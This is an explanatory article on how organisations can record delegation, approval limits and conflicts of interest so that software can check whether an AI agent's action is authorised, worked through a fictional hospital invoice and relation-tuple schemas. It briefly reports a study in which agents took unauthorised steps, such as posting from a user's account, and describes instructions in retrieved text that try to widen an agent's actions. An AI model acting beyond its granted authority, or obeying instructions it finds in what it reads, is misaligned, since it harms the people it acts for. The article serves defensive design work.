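# Who may authorise an AI agent's action: recording delegation, approvers and conflicts of interest so that a machine can check them

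## What it means to authorise an AI agent's action

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by acting on other systems, for example by looking up records, sending messages, editing files or paying bills. Authorising one of its actions means deciding, under the organisation's rules, that the action may go ahead. Organisations have long authorised their staff's actions using spending limits, lists of signatories and rules about who stands in for absent staff. With agents, software proposes the action and often checks it too, so rules that a finance clerk could remember must be written in a form that a program can read.

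*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes agents as systems that can make decisions and act with limited human supervision in pursuit of complex goals. An agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation whose business it is doing, and it acts through tools, which are functions such as "send email" or "pay supplier". The software around the model gives it a list of tools and the inputs each one needs. To use a tool, the model produces a structured request, known as a tool call, that names the tool and fills in the inputs. The software runs the request and returns the result to the model, which may then change its plan.

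*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool call broadly enough to include both looking up an invoice and paying it. It cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that change things rather than only read them.

Agents are harder to authorise than ordinary programs because nobody writes down their steps in advance. Zhou and Zhang's (2026) survey of research from 2024 to 2026, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, points out that a user typically states a goal and the agent chooses the operations as it learns more. Two ways of reaching the same goal may use different records and services, and permission for one does not necessarily cover the other. Finishing the task therefore does not show that the agent stayed within its authority.

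### Identity and authority

Authentication establishes who is making a request, while authorisation establishes whether the requested action is permitted. A request can be authenticated without being authorised. For example, a hospital's payment system may verify that a request came from the hospital's own purchasing agent but have no evidence that anyone with the standing to approve the payment has approved it. Access to a tool does not establish authorisation either. Zhou and Zhang write that availability shows what an agent can call, while authorisation governs what it is allowed to do.

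Two components turn the second question into a working control. A verifier is the program, model or person that decides whether a proposed action is authorised. An enforcement point is the place outside the model where the action goes through or stops. Security engineers call these the policy decision point and the policy enforcement point. In a hospital, the verifier might be a set of rules in the finance system, and the enforcement point a payment gateway that releases money only if the verifier decides that the payment is authorised. Both have to work, because a refusal has no effect if the gateway doesn't enforce it, and the gateway will release the wrong payments if the verifier's data is wrong.

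Surapani and colleagues argue that the model running an agent should not be its own verifier. They treat language models as unreliable judges of authority, whose output the authorisation process should examine. They also want the check made at each tool call, because with a single check at startup, every later step would be taken on trust. This is an old principle in computer security called complete mediation.

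Most verifiers today work from three kinds of record. One is the access list, which belongs to a resource and specifies who may use it and how. A payment system's list might let one agent submit payments and let auditors only read them.

A role, such as "budget holder", is a named set of entitlements that an organisation assigns to a post. Whoever holds the post has those entitlements until they leave it.

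A token is data that a program sends with a request to show that an issuer has granted it access. Under OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, a token can have an expiry time and a scope, which is a short label for what its holder may do.

Each record leaves out a good deal. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of August 2026, warns that many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who gets hold of them, and that a static key for a software service does not prove the caller's identity. People also give agents their own passwords, and then nobody can tell from the logs what the person did and what the agent did. Even a properly issued token tends to be coarse. The scope "email.send", an example from Surapani and colleagues, has no place for the recipient, the content or the person who set the task. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked industry for comments on open questions,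 including how an agent could prove its authority to perform a specific action.

### The Northway invoice

A fictional example shows how much a verifier may need to know. A hospital's purchasing agent, working through a sub-agent that handles payments, proposes to pay £48,000 to a supplier called Northway. Payments above £25,000 need the budget holder's approval. Priya, the budget holder, can approve up to £60,000 but is on leave from 1 to 14 June. Priya has named Tom as deputy for payments up to £50,000, and Tom may not pass that role to anyone else. Lena, the finance director, can approve payments up to £100,000.

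| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Tom discloses shares in Northway |
| 1 June | Priya's leave begins |
| 3 June | Tom approves version 1 of the invoice |
| 4 June | Version 2 of the invoice changes the bank account |
| 5 June | Lena approves version 2 |
| 14 June | Priya's leave ends |

An email thread about the invoice also contains the sentence "Tom has approved, go ahead".

Great Western Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust in England has rules much like these. Its *Standing Financial Instructions* (Bogle, Webb and Coles, 2026) define a budget holder as the director or officer with delegated authority to manage a specific area of the trust's business. The trust must keep a list of the staff who may certify invoices. A rule that names an officer also covers anyone duly authorised to represent that officer during an absence. Nobody may raise a requisition, receive the goods and certify the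 invoice for the same purchase. This is an example of separation of duties, which requires different people to carry out certain steps of one task.

The limits vary between hospitals. At Great Western, a budget holder can approve invoices up to £10,000, and a £48,000 invoice would need a divisional director's approval. Leicestershire Partnership NHS Trust's *Scheme of Delegation from Standing Financial Instructions* (2026) sets the budget holder's limit at £25,000, and the same invoice would need approval from a head of service. Priya's £60,000 limit is higher than both budget holders' limits.

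The two trusts define an invoice's amount differently. Great Western's invoice limits exclude value added tax, while Leicestershire Partnership NHS Trust includes any of the tax that it cannot recover. An invoice for £48,000 before tax at 20 per cent comes to £57,600. If the Leicestershire trust could not recover the tax, the decision would move up from a head of service to the deputy director of finance. A verifier that used the wrong definition could therefore pick the wrong approver, even if it had the right limit. In the Northway case, £48,000 is the whole sum.

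The new bank account is a separate reason for suspicion. The NHS Counter Fraud Authority's *Payment Diversion Fraud* describes mandate fraud, in which someone poses as a regular supplier and persuades an organisation to change the account it pays. The fraudsters sometimes learn about regular payments from corrupt staff. Under the guidance, NHS bodies should manage conflicts of interest so that nobody can manipulate the controls over payment details. Suppliers do change banks, though, and nothing in the Northway facts shows fraud.

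### Where identity, delegation and approval sit in a deployed system

Zhou and Zhang sort researchers' mechanisms into four families, and all four would apply to the Northway payment. Policy specification turns a sentence such as "payments above £25,000 need the budget holder's approval" into a rule that software can run. Identity and delegation mechanisms establish which agent is acting and for whom, and limit what each agent receives. Action enforcement checks the actual call at the payment system. Information-flow control governs where data may go, including whether the agent may send the invoice to an outside service for processing.

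This scheme distinguishes a grant from an approval. A grant gives an agent part of a user's authority for a task, under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy. An approval is an explicit confirmation, from the user or a designated reviewer, that allows a sensitive operation to go ahead or widens the grant. The hospital might grant its purchasing agent authority to settle routine invoices, but the Northway payment would still need an approval because of its size.

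Some systems require approval at a specific step. Progent, which checks each tool call against a written policy, requires approval before the policy can expand. SUDP ties the user's approval to a standardised description of one operation. A separate custodian holds the credentials, checks the grant and carries out only the matching operation, so the agent never holds a credential that it could use for another payment.

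NIST's practical objection to asking a person every time is that people who face constant requests learn to click "allow" without reading, and their approvals stop being evidence of a decision. A threshold such as the hospital's £25,000 reserves human attention for the payments where it matters most, but it also makes each remaining approval more important.

Restrictions can also be lost between one component and the next. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who lets an agent send one particular summary to one person, Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues a token that says only that the agent may send mail. The mail service can verify that the token is genuine, but it cannot enforce limits that the token leaves out. A token for "supplier payments" would likewise omit the payee, amount and account number of the Northway payment. A genuine token can also become out of date before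 it expires, because another agent has already spent the money, an earlier attempt at the same payment has succeeded, or someone has withdrawn the grant.

The hardest thing to decide is what authority to give the text an agent reads. Zhou and Zhang separate what a source may inform from what it may authorise. A trusted staff directory can supply the address of a recipient whom the user has already allowed. If a retrieved document contains an instruction to copy in Bob as well, that is a proposal to add a recipient, and the agent needs authority from elsewhere to act on it. They extend the point to very short answers. When a system checks with a source whether a draft is ready for release and accepts only "yes" or "no", a "yes" still counts only if the source has authority to approve the release.

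Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* and found that assistants often still organise identity and authority around one person. The standard chat format typically has a single "user" role for all human input. In the hospital, that user may be a purchasing clerk with no part in the approval, while Priya, Tom and Lena appear to the model only as names in documents and emails. Surapani and colleagues use a more detailed scheme, with layers for humans, the deploying organisation, the main agent, its sub-agents and the tools. But the three approvers and the clerk would all fall into the top layer, so a verifier could not tell from the layers alone which of them can approve £48,000.

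To check whether an AI agent's action was authorised, a verifier needs an authority record, which is a store of facts about roles, delegations, interests and approvals. Software can hold these facts as relation tuples, each linking an object to a subject by a named relation. Without such a record, the verifier has to reconstruct the facts from whatever text it can find.

### Four questions about one payment

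Tom's authority comes from Priya, and Priya's comes from the hospital. Likewise, the payment sub-agent gets its task from the purchasing agent, which gets its own from the hospital. A verifier has to trace each delegation chain back to its origin and check every link's limit, dates and conditions, including the ban on further deputising.

The rule requires the budget holder's approval. Priya is the budget holder but is away, Tom is her named deputy, and Lena has a higher limit than either of them. To identify the right approver, the verifier must determine whether the hospital's rules base the authority to approve on holding a particular post, standing in for its holder, or having a high enough limit.

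A verifier has to check whether the approver has a conflict of interest. Tom owns shares in the company that would receive the money, and he disclosed this in March. Depending on the organisation, a disclosed interest may bar the person from the decision, require a second approver, or require nothing further. The verifier has to find out which of these applies to Tom and Northway.

An approval must cover the specific payment the agent is about to make. Suppose Tom approved version 1 of an invoice and Lena approved version 2, which had a different bank account. Whichever approval the agent relies on, the verifier must compare it with the payee, amount and account in the actual tool call, and check that it still stands at the moment of payment. The verifier can't do this from a message like "Tom has approved, go ahead", which doesn't include the version, amount or account.

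## The power to approve and the permission to act

Lena approves the second version of the Northway invoice by clicking a button. Her click counts as an approval only if the hospital's rules give that effect to a click by someone in her post. If a visitor sat down at Lena's desk and clicked the same button, the log entry would be the same, but the visitor would not have approved the invoice.

The philosopher John Searle distinguished brute facts, such as the click, from institutional facts, such as the approval, which exist only under a system of rules. In chess, the position of the pieces is a brute fact, and checkmate is an institutional one. Searle held that every institutional fact rests on rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C", as Grossi and Jones explain in *Constitutive Norms and Counts-as Conditionals*. For the invoice, X is Lena's click, Y is the hospital's approval, and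 C is the hospital's financial rules.

Searle called these rules constitutive, to distinguish them from rules that tell people how to behave. The legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin pointed out that an act that fails to meet a constitutive rule is void, not punishable for that failure. A clerk with no approval limit who clicks "approve" on a £48,000 invoice by mistake may deserve no blame, but the invoice is still unapproved. An officer who breaks a ban on approving invoices from home may face discipline, but the approval is still valid unless the rules make it depend on the officer's location.

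### "Counts as" written as logic

Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot turned Searle's form into a logical conditional in *A Formal Characterisation of Institutionalised Power* (1996):

A ⇒ₛ B

It reads "in institution s, A counts as B". A person has the institutional power to bring about B when some act of theirs counts as B in that institution. A second symbol, Dₛ, marks what holds within the institution, so DₛB means roughly "as far as s is concerned, B is the case". Two principles connect the symbols:

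1. (A ⇒ₛ B) → Dₛ(A → B)
2. (A ⇒ₛ B) → (A → DₛA)

Under the first principle, a counts-as rule commits the institution to "if A, then B". Under the second, when A happens, the institution recognises that it has happened. Let A be "Lena approves version 2" and B be "version 2 has approval", and suppose that the hospital has the rule A ⇒ₛ B. Lena clicks, so A is true and the hospital recognises it by the second principle. The hospital is committed to "if A, then B" by the first, so DₛB follows, which means that version 2 has approval as far as the hospital is concerned. The subscript limits this conclusion to the hospital, so it doesn't establish how a bank, a supplier or a court would regard the invoice.

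The derivation needs only the rule and the act, so whoever writes the rule has to put any limits, dates and exceptions into A. Here, A is that Tom approves the invoice, the invoice is for no more than £50,000, and Priya is on leave. If A were only that Tom approves the invoice, his approval of a £55,000 invoice would count too, and no further fact could undo that conclusion.

Jones and Sergot also deal with people who get someone else to use a power. Suppose that x has the power to marry couples by performing a ritual, and y induces x to perform it. The marriage is valid, but y has not gained the power to marry anyone. Their logic therefore has no general step from A ⇒ₛ B to (A and C) ⇒ₛ B. With such a step, "x performs the ritual, and y made x do it" would also count as the marriage, and y would appear to hold the power. An AI agent that persuades Lena to approve an invoice is in y's position,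 so the record should name Lena as the approver.

The most disputed core principle is transitivity, which allows chains. If Tom's click counts as the deputy's approval, and the deputy's approval counts as the budget holder's, then Tom's click counts as the budget holder's approval. Grossi and Jones report that critics have hardly challenged the other principles.

An "approved" status is useful because it reduces the number of rules, a point Grossi and Jones take from the legal philosopher Alf Ross. Suppose three different acts can approve an invoice and approval has four consequences, such as releasing the money and updating the ledger. Linking each act directly to each consequence takes 12 rules. With an "approved" status in between, it takes seven: three for what counts as approval and four for what follows from it. When the hospital appoints another deputy, it adds one rule instead of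 four.

Software can run rules of this kind. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller, 2025) describes eFLINT, a language that represents powers separately from permissions and duties. One sample definition, for marriage, lists who may officiate and who the spouses are, and specifies that the act creates a valid marriage and ends the marriage attempt. An invoice rule could likewise name the approver and the invoice, create the status "approved" and end the status "awaiting approval".

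Eleven software systems have used eFLINT. But van Binsbergen and colleagues consider two earlier steps subjective and open to dispute: interpreting the source text and deciding whether the facts of a case fit it. Someone at the hospital would still have to decide what "on leave" means before a verifier could apply it.

### Ability, permission and power

In 1913 the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished legal power, physical power and permission, which software often merges. He imagined a landowner who has promised one neighbour, Y, not to sell to another, Z. The owner still has the legal power to transfer the title to Z by selling the land, but also needs the physical power to do whatever the sale requires. Because of the promise, the owner lacks permission (Hohfeld's "privilege") as against Y to make the sale. Sergot similarly notes in *Normative Positions* that a person can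 have the power to marry a couple without having permission, or any practical possibility, to use it.

In the hospital, a person has the ability to approve if they can press "approve", permission if nothing prohibits them from pressing it, and power if their approval is effective. An access-list entry such as "Lena: approve" could record any of the three. The payment system uses the entry to decide whether to show Lena the button, so it controls her ability, but a reader may assume that it also establishes her power.

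| Case | Ability | Permission | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A budget holder approves an invoice within the limit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An IT administrator's account happens to show the button | Yes | No | No |
| A trainer may press the button to demonstrate it | Yes | Yes | No |
| An officer has the power, but the chief executive has forbidden its use this time | Yes | No | Yes |
| An officer within the limit has no working login | No | Yes | Yes |

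*Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (Marino, Sileno and colleagues, 2026) formally defines two of these mismatches for systems of AI agents. It models the steps each actor can take at a given moment and separately lists the powers in force at that moment. An "illegitimate ability" is a step that an actor can take now but that none of the actor's powers covers. An "ungrounded power" is a power that its holder cannot use, now or later.

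Their example is an owner who leaves goods with a broker to sell. After the sale, the broker still has the power to sell, although the goods are gone. If the broker goes bankrupt before selling, the power lapses, but the broker still has the goods and can hand them to a buyer. A former employee whose account still works is in much the same position as the bankrupt broker.

The model updates the list of powers and duties even when the person who acted lacked the power to do so, and it does not determine whether such an act has its intended effect. This gap matters for approvals because, although the model could flag the administrator's click as illegitimate, the hospital would need a further rule to make the click void.

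The officer in the fourth row is the difficult case for a verifier because the chief executive's instruction, "do not approve this invoice", can be read in two ways. If it is only a prohibition, the approval is effective even though the officer disobeyed, but if the hospital's rules make compliance a condition of approving, there is no approval. An authority record therefore needs separate entries for powers and prohibitions, along with a rule for what the payment gateway does when an officer has the power to approve but is prohibited from using it. A cautious hospital might hold the payment while still recording the approval as effective. A conflict of interest raises the same question of whether the approval is void or the approver has only broken a rule.

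The US Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a case discussed in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026). A police sergeant ran a licence plate search in return for payment, which department policy forbade. The court held that he had not exceeded authorised access, because the policy restricted the purpose of the search, not entry to the database. The case concerned a computer crime statute, so it is only an analogy for approvals, but it shows that a person can breach a policy and keep the entitlement.

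AI agents often do things they are able but not permitted to do. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 286 tasks in a test environment. They deliberately made an unauthorised step possible in each task, though the agent could finish without it. In one task, the user asked for help with a programming error and allowed the agent to consult a forum, but the agent posted there from the user's account.

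Zhang and colleagues ran four models 6,864 times in total, and the agents went beyond their instructions in 19.2 per cent of runs. Setting the models to reason for longer made almost no difference. The rate was 14.0 per cent when the agent consulted the user before finishing and 21.6 per cent when it did not, though this does not prove that asking caused the difference. They built the tasks from 44 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, so the results describe situations known to cause trouble, not everyday work. The figures also measure obedience to a user, and an agent could follow its instructions perfectly and still pay an invoice on the word of someone who had no power to approve it.

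Institutions can also divide a power. *AuthorityLens* (2026) describes a banking system in which a case handler can only request payments and a payment reviewer can only approve them. Either may be a person or a language model. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) adds a distinction between approving one request and controlling the rule that governs it. Tom may be able to approve an invoice but not change the £25,000 threshold. A policy administrator who cannot approve anything may still be able to change it. Someone who took over the administrator's account could raise the threshold to £50,000, and the Northway payment would no longer need approval.

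If an AI agent presses "approve" using Lena's login, the hospital has to decide whose act that is. Wu cites a comment in the main US summary of agency law that computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", and argues that an agent carrying out a user's task should be presumed to share that user's right to access a website. By analogy, the click might be Lena's. But the right to access a site doesn't include the power to approve, and the hospital can make its own rule that an approval counts only if Lena gives it personally. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu write that an automated system has only the authority a principal has granted it. They warn that where controls are missing, such systems act up to the limit of what they can do.

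### Actual authority and ratification

The law of agency, which governs how one person can act for another, is a good test of how much an authority record can hold. Lawyers call the person who acts an agent, but "representative" avoids confusion with AI agents. The person represented is the principal. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a representative has actual authority if two conditions hold at the time of acting: the representative believes that the principal wants the act done, and that belief is reasonable given what the principal has communicated.

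A verifier can represent an express grant quite well, as a record of who gave what authority to whom and until when. A principal's revocation takes effect when the representative has notice of it, so the record needs that date as well as the date the principal decided to revoke.

Implied authority is harder to check. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a manager who hands an assistant an urgent document at 3 p.m. that must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant chooses a $150 courier over services costing $100 and $75. Desai and Riedl conclude that the assistant probably had authority to do so, because the document was urgent and the manager gave no other instructions. No record would contain a grant about couriers, so a verifier would have to judge what was reasonable or ask the manager. A hospital can avoid this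 problem for payments by counting only written grants, but its agents would then have to stop and ask about some steps that a sensible assistant would take without asking.

In *Ratification*, DeMott, who as Reporter was responsible for drafting the Restatement, describes ratification as the principal's one-sided agreement to be bound by an earlier unauthorised act. Once the principal ratifies, the law treats the act as if the representative had actual authority when it took place.

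A record can represent ratification if it stores both when the ratification was given and when it takes effect. Suppose that a clerk without authority orders £5,000 of surgical gloves on Monday and the hospital ratifies the order on Wednesday. A verifier that refused the order on Monday was right, but from Wednesday the law treats Monday's order as authorised. The ratification should therefore be a new entry that leaves the old one in place, so that an auditor can still see what information the verifier had on Monday. A payment gateway should not release money because somebody will probably ratify the payment later.

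A later approval does not always ratify an earlier act. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* reports a case about unsolicited text messages in which the court held that a company could not ratify the act of a sender that was not its agent. Ratification also requires an earlier act to affirm. Lena's approval on 5 June does not ratify Tom's of 3 June, because they approved different versions of the invoice. Hers is a new approval and needs its own basis in the hospital's rules.

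### Apparent authority, the hardest case for a record

The Restatement defines apparent authority, which *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls ostensible authority, as a power to affect the principal's legal relations with a third party. It exists when the third party reasonably believes that the representative has authority and the belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) contrasts this with actual authority, which depends on the representative's reasonable belief.

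Suppose the hospital tells Northway that Tom places its orders. Months later it withdraws that role but forgets to tell Northway, and Tom orders £10,000 of equipment. Tom's actual authority has ended, but his apparent authority lasts as long as Northway can reasonably believe he is still authorised. The hospital may therefore have to pay for an order that its own record correctly marked as unauthorised.

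This is a serious objection to the view that a record can settle who has authority, because the answer depends on what a supplier believed and whether the belief was reasonable, and the hospital could not have stored either fact in advance. Under a related rule, estoppel, a principal can be liable even if it never made any statement about a person's authority. Someone must have mistakenly believed in that authority and relied on the belief to their detriment, and the principal must have carelessly caused the belief, or known of it and taken no reasonable steps to correct it.

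AI agents that deal with outsiders add to the risk of liability. Desai and Riedl cite the case of Air Canada, which a Canadian tribunal held liable in 2024 for bad advice its chatbot gave a passenger. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that the existing doctrine of apparent authority already covers chatbots' promises, without treating AI as a legal person.

The subscript in Jones and Sergot's conditional marks the institution whose rules apply, so Tom's order can count as binding in the law of agency without counting as authorised under the hospital's rules. The Restatement also calls apparent authority a power, and separately gives representatives a duty to act only within their actual authority. Like Hohfeld's landowner, Tom can therefore have the power to bind the hospital without having permission to do so. A verifier deciding whether to let the order go out should check actual authority,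 and a well-kept record is good evidence of that. Whether the hospital owes Northway money afterwards is a separate question.

The hospital also has some control over what outsiders can reasonably believe, because it can record what it has told suppliers and write to them when a role changes. Desai and Riedl argue that software can do more than the law does with human representatives, because it can require a third party to know the extent of the authority before dealing. If Northway's ordering system had to fetch Tom's current limit before accepting an order, Northway would struggle to show that it reasonably believed in a higher one. The belief must also be traceable to the principal, so the words "Tom has approved, go ahead" give nobody apparent authority unless they come from the hospital or someone it has put forward to speak for it.

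Some cases will remain, because people place orders by telephone and rely on old letters and long habit. A record can settle whether an enforcement point should release an action, but the hospital may still owe money after a refusal. If Northway has already delivered the equipment on Tom's word, the verifier should still refuse the payment and pass the case to someone with the power to ratify the order.

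## Writing authority down as relations

Software can check the facts in an authority record reliably only if they share a fixed form. Several systems now use a form that Google developed for Zanzibar, the service that decides, for example, who may open a document in Google Drive. Pang, Caceres and colleagues (2019) report in *Zanzibar* that the service handles trillions of access lists and millions of requests per second.

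### One fact, one tuple

Zanzibar stores each fact as a relation tuple, written in this form:

object#relation@subject

For example, `budget:supplies#holder@user:priya` means that Priya is the holder of the supplies budget. The word before each colon names a type, here a budget and a user. A subject can also be a set of people, such as `group:finance#member`, which stands for every member of the finance group. A hospital can then give the whole group access with one tuple and later change only the membership.

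Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, apply this design to AI agents and define it formally. A tuple is (o, ℓ, x), where o is a protected object, ℓ is the name of a relation, and x is a person or another object. A check is then a test of set membership:

Check(u, ℓ, o) is true exactly when u ∈ Users(o, ℓ)

In words, the check is true if subject u is in the set of users who hold relation ℓ to object o.

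A typed schema lists the types of object, the relations each type can have, and the types of subject allowed in each relation. OpenFGA, an open-source system modelled on Zanzibar, rejects any tuple that breaks the schema. In an example from OpenFGA's *Concepts*, only users can be viewers of a document, so a folder cannot be recorded as a viewer. A hospital schema that allows only people as deputies would likewise block a tuple naming the payment agent as deputy, but not one naming the wrong person.

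### Combining sets of people

Many entitlements follow from other facts, and it would be wasteful to store a tuple for each. A schema can instead define one set of people in terms of others. OpenFGA's *Configuration Language* uses ordinary words for the set operations:

- "Or" forms a union. `viewer: [user] or editor` means that the viewers of a document are the people recorded as viewers plus all its editors.
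- "And" forms an intersection, which contains only people who are in both sets.
- "But not" forms an exclusion. `viewer: [user] but not blocked` removes anyone on a block list, and a hospital could remove approvers with a conflict of interest in the same way.
- "From" follows a link to another object. `viewer from parent_folder` gives a document the viewers of the folder that contains it.

Ibrahim and Li use an intersection to limit agents. An agent may view a folder only if it has an active session in the relevant part of the organisation and its authority traces back to a person who may view the folder. In their example, a user called Bob delegates to an agent for one hour. When the hour ends or somebody removes the session, the agent no longer meets both conditions and loses access.

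Limits and dates are harder to write as relations, because an amount such as £50,000 is neither a person nor an object. OpenFGA gives the maximum amount for a bank transfer as an example. It handles such cases by attaching a condition to a tuple, such as "the amount is no more than the limit" or "today is before the expiry date". If the condition is false, the check ignores the tuple.

### The Northway facts and one query

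A schema for the Northway payment could look like this:

```
type user
type supplier
  relations
    define shareholder: [user]
type budget
  relations
    define holder: [user with limit]
    define deputy: [user with limit_and_dates]
    define finance_director: [user with limit]
    define power_to_approve: holder or deputy
type invoice
  relations
    define budget: [budget]
    define payee: [supplier]
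    define approved_by: [user]
    define power_to_approve: power_to_approve from budget
```

The last line gives the power to approve an invoice to whoever has that power for the budget that pays it. Ten tuples then hold the facts:

| Tuple | Condition |
|---|---|
| `budget:supplies#holder@user:priya` | Up to £60,000 |
| `budget:supplies#deputy@user:tom` | Up to £50,000, from 1 to 14 June |
| `budget:supplies#finance_director@user:lena` | Up to £100,000 |
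| `invoice:northway-v1#budget@budget:supplies` | None |
| `invoice:northway-v2#budget@budget:supplies` | None |
| `invoice:northway-v1#payee@supplier:northway` | None |
| `invoice:northway-v2#payee@supplier:northway` | None |
| `supplier:northway#shareholder@user:tom` | None |
| `invoice:northway-v1#approved_by@user:tom` | None |
| `invoice:northway-v2#approved_by@user:lena` | None |

Suppose that on 3 June the verifier needs to know whether Tom has the power to approve version 1, for £48,000. It runs this check:

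Check(user:tom, power_to_approve, invoice:northway-v1)

1. The schema derives the power to approve an invoice from its budget. Version 1 belongs to the supplies budget, so the check moves there.
2. For a budget, the set is the holder or the deputy. The only holder is Priya, so Tom does not qualify that way.
3. Tom is recorded as deputy, subject to a condition. £48,000 is within his £50,000 limit, and 3 June falls between 1 and 14 June, so the condition is true.
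4. Tom is in the set, and the answer is yes.

The same check on 15 June would return no, as would a check for £52,000.

The limit and dates come from the stored tuple, while the amount and today's date come with the request. If a request also includes its own limit, OpenFGA uses the stored one, so an agent cannot raise Tom's limit by sending a higher one. But an agent that reported a £55,000 invoice as £45,000 would still pass the check. The payment gateway should therefore take the amount from the actual tool call and the date from its own clock.

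Tom's shares are in the record, but they didn't affect the answer because no rule in the schema refers to them. Lena's tuple has no effect either. Adding "or finance_director" to the budget's rule would let her approve, and the hospital has to decide whether its rules justify that change.

Some rules need more than set membership. If a payment needs approval from two of three directors, a check has to count approvals as well as establish who gave them. Ibrahim and Li state that their basic algebra has no general counting operator. They would have a trusted program outside the algebra confirm that enough people have agreed, and only then add the tuple that grants the authority.

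### Checks against old data

A correct rule can still give the wrong answer if the check uses an old copy of the record. Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem. In their example, Alice removes Bob from a folder's access list and then asks Charlie to put new documents in the folder. If the server checks a copy of the list from before Bob's removal, Bob can read the new documents, which Alice never meant him to see.

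Google keeps copies of Zanzibar's data in dozens of places around the world, and synchronising them all before every check would be slow. Zanzibar uses a small token called a zookie, which encodes a time. Before saving new content, an application runs a check against the latest data and receives a zookie, which it stores with the content. Later checks on that content include the zookie, and Zanzibar answers them from data at least as recent as the encoded time. For example, if Bob loses access to a document and Charlie then adds text, the new zookie's time is later than Bob's removal, so Bob cannot see the new text.

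This protects new content from old permissions, but a payment could still be approved under a permission withdrawn after the invoice arrived. Suppose the hospital withdraws Tom's role as deputy at 10:00. If a new version of the invoice arrives at 10:05, its zookie guarantees that a check will include the withdrawal. If the version arrived at 9:55, the check could use data from 9:55, when Tom was still deputy. A payment gateway should therefore check against the latest data at the moment of payment, as Zanzibar does when someone changes content.

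Zanzibar's successors differ in whether their default checks use current data. According to OpenFGA's *Query Consistency Modes*, OpenFGA keeps no cache by default, so its checks are current. An operator who turns the cache on for speed can still request a fresh answer for a particular check. As of September 2026, OpenFGA was only considering a token like the zookie. AuthZed warns that default checks in SpiceDB, a similar system, can miss recent changes, within a window set mainly by a five-second interval.

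Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, measured the delay from fresh checks on a test system for exchanging trade documents. Looking up the agreement and whether anyone had revoked it added about 20 milliseconds to each tool call, or roughly one second over a 50-step plan. After a revocation, the first refusal came within 34 milliseconds. Reusing decisions for five seconds almost eliminated the delay but allowed 99 more decisions after the revocation. Another version, which read the agreement but not the separate register of revocations, allowed 439 decisions in 30 seconds and refused none.

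A one-second delay might matter when an agent makes thousands of small lookups, but it matters little when a hospital is about to release £48,000.

### The same query as a logic rule or a signed token

Relation tuples are not the only way to write authority down. Datalog is a language of if-then rules over stored facts. With comparisons added, Tom's case becomes:

```
power_to_approve(P, I) :-
    budget(I, B), deputy(P, B, Limit, From, To),
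    amount(I, A), A <= Limit,
    today(D), From <= D, D <= To.
```

Person P has the power to approve invoice I if P is a deputy for the invoice's budget, the amount is within P's limit, and today is within P's dates. Oso's *Time-Based Checks* has a similar rule for access to a code repository. In its example, Alice can read the code because her membership runs until 2033, and Bob's access ended with his membership in 2022.

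A single logic rule can cover people, money and dates. It can also require two different approvers, P and Q, by stating that P is not Q. The basic relation algebra cannot express that requirement. However, someone has to supply the rule engine with facts. OpenFGA's *Documentation Index* distinguishes policy engines, which evaluate rules over data, from relationship engines, which store the relations and query them. A hospital using a policy engine would have to collect current facts from its personnel and finance systems and solve the stale-read problem itself.

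Older logic languages for authorisation, such as Binder, SecPAL and DKAL, also track who asserted each fact. In DKAL, if Tom tells the verifier that he is deputy, the verifier learns only that Tom said so, and needs a further rule before it may rely on the claim. But all these languages assume that somebody has already put the statement into a structured form, as Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) point out in *Standing, Not Truth*, and an email thread about an invoice is not in that form.

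The hospital could give Tom a digitally signed token stating that he may approve invoices on the supplies budget up to £50,000 from 1 to 14 June. The gateway would verify the signature, check the amount and date against the token, and accept or refuse the approval. It would not need to consult a database, so this works even when the central record is offline.

But a token's contents are fixed once the hospital issues it. If the hospital removed Tom on 4 June, the token would still pass until 14 June. The gateway could prevent this by checking a list of cancelled tokens, but then it could no longer work offline. Ibrahim and Li add that each delegation from one agent to another can require another token nested in the last. Lee and Lee prefer live checks but concede that tokens let an issuer cancel one branch of a delegation, whereas revoking an agreement in their own design ends the authority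 of every agent under it.

The two approaches can work together. In the design by Ibrahim and Li, a token delivers a fact such as "this agent has a delegation from Bob". A central service verifies the fact and adds it to the record, which later checks use.

*The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) proposes an alternative schema with more in each entry. Its authority tuple has six elements: an actor, an action, an object, a bounded context, a justification chain and a "DNA-Coefficient". For Tom, the context would be the dates and limit, and the justification chain would lead back to his appointment by Priya. The coefficient measures how far an organisation's documented authority differs from actual practice, as it would if everyone at the hospital took large invoices to Lena regardless of the rules.

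An auditor might well want to know that. It is less clear how a verifier should use the coefficient, because a payment must be either approved or refused, and common practice does not by itself give Lena the power to approve it. Shariff says that the method for estimating the coefficient is a proposal that has not been validated, and that a pilot is still to come.

### Who may write the record

All these formats depend on controlling who can change the recorded facts. If the purchasing agent could add `budget:supplies#deputy@user:sam`, every later check on Sam could be correct and still let through an approval the hospital never authorised.

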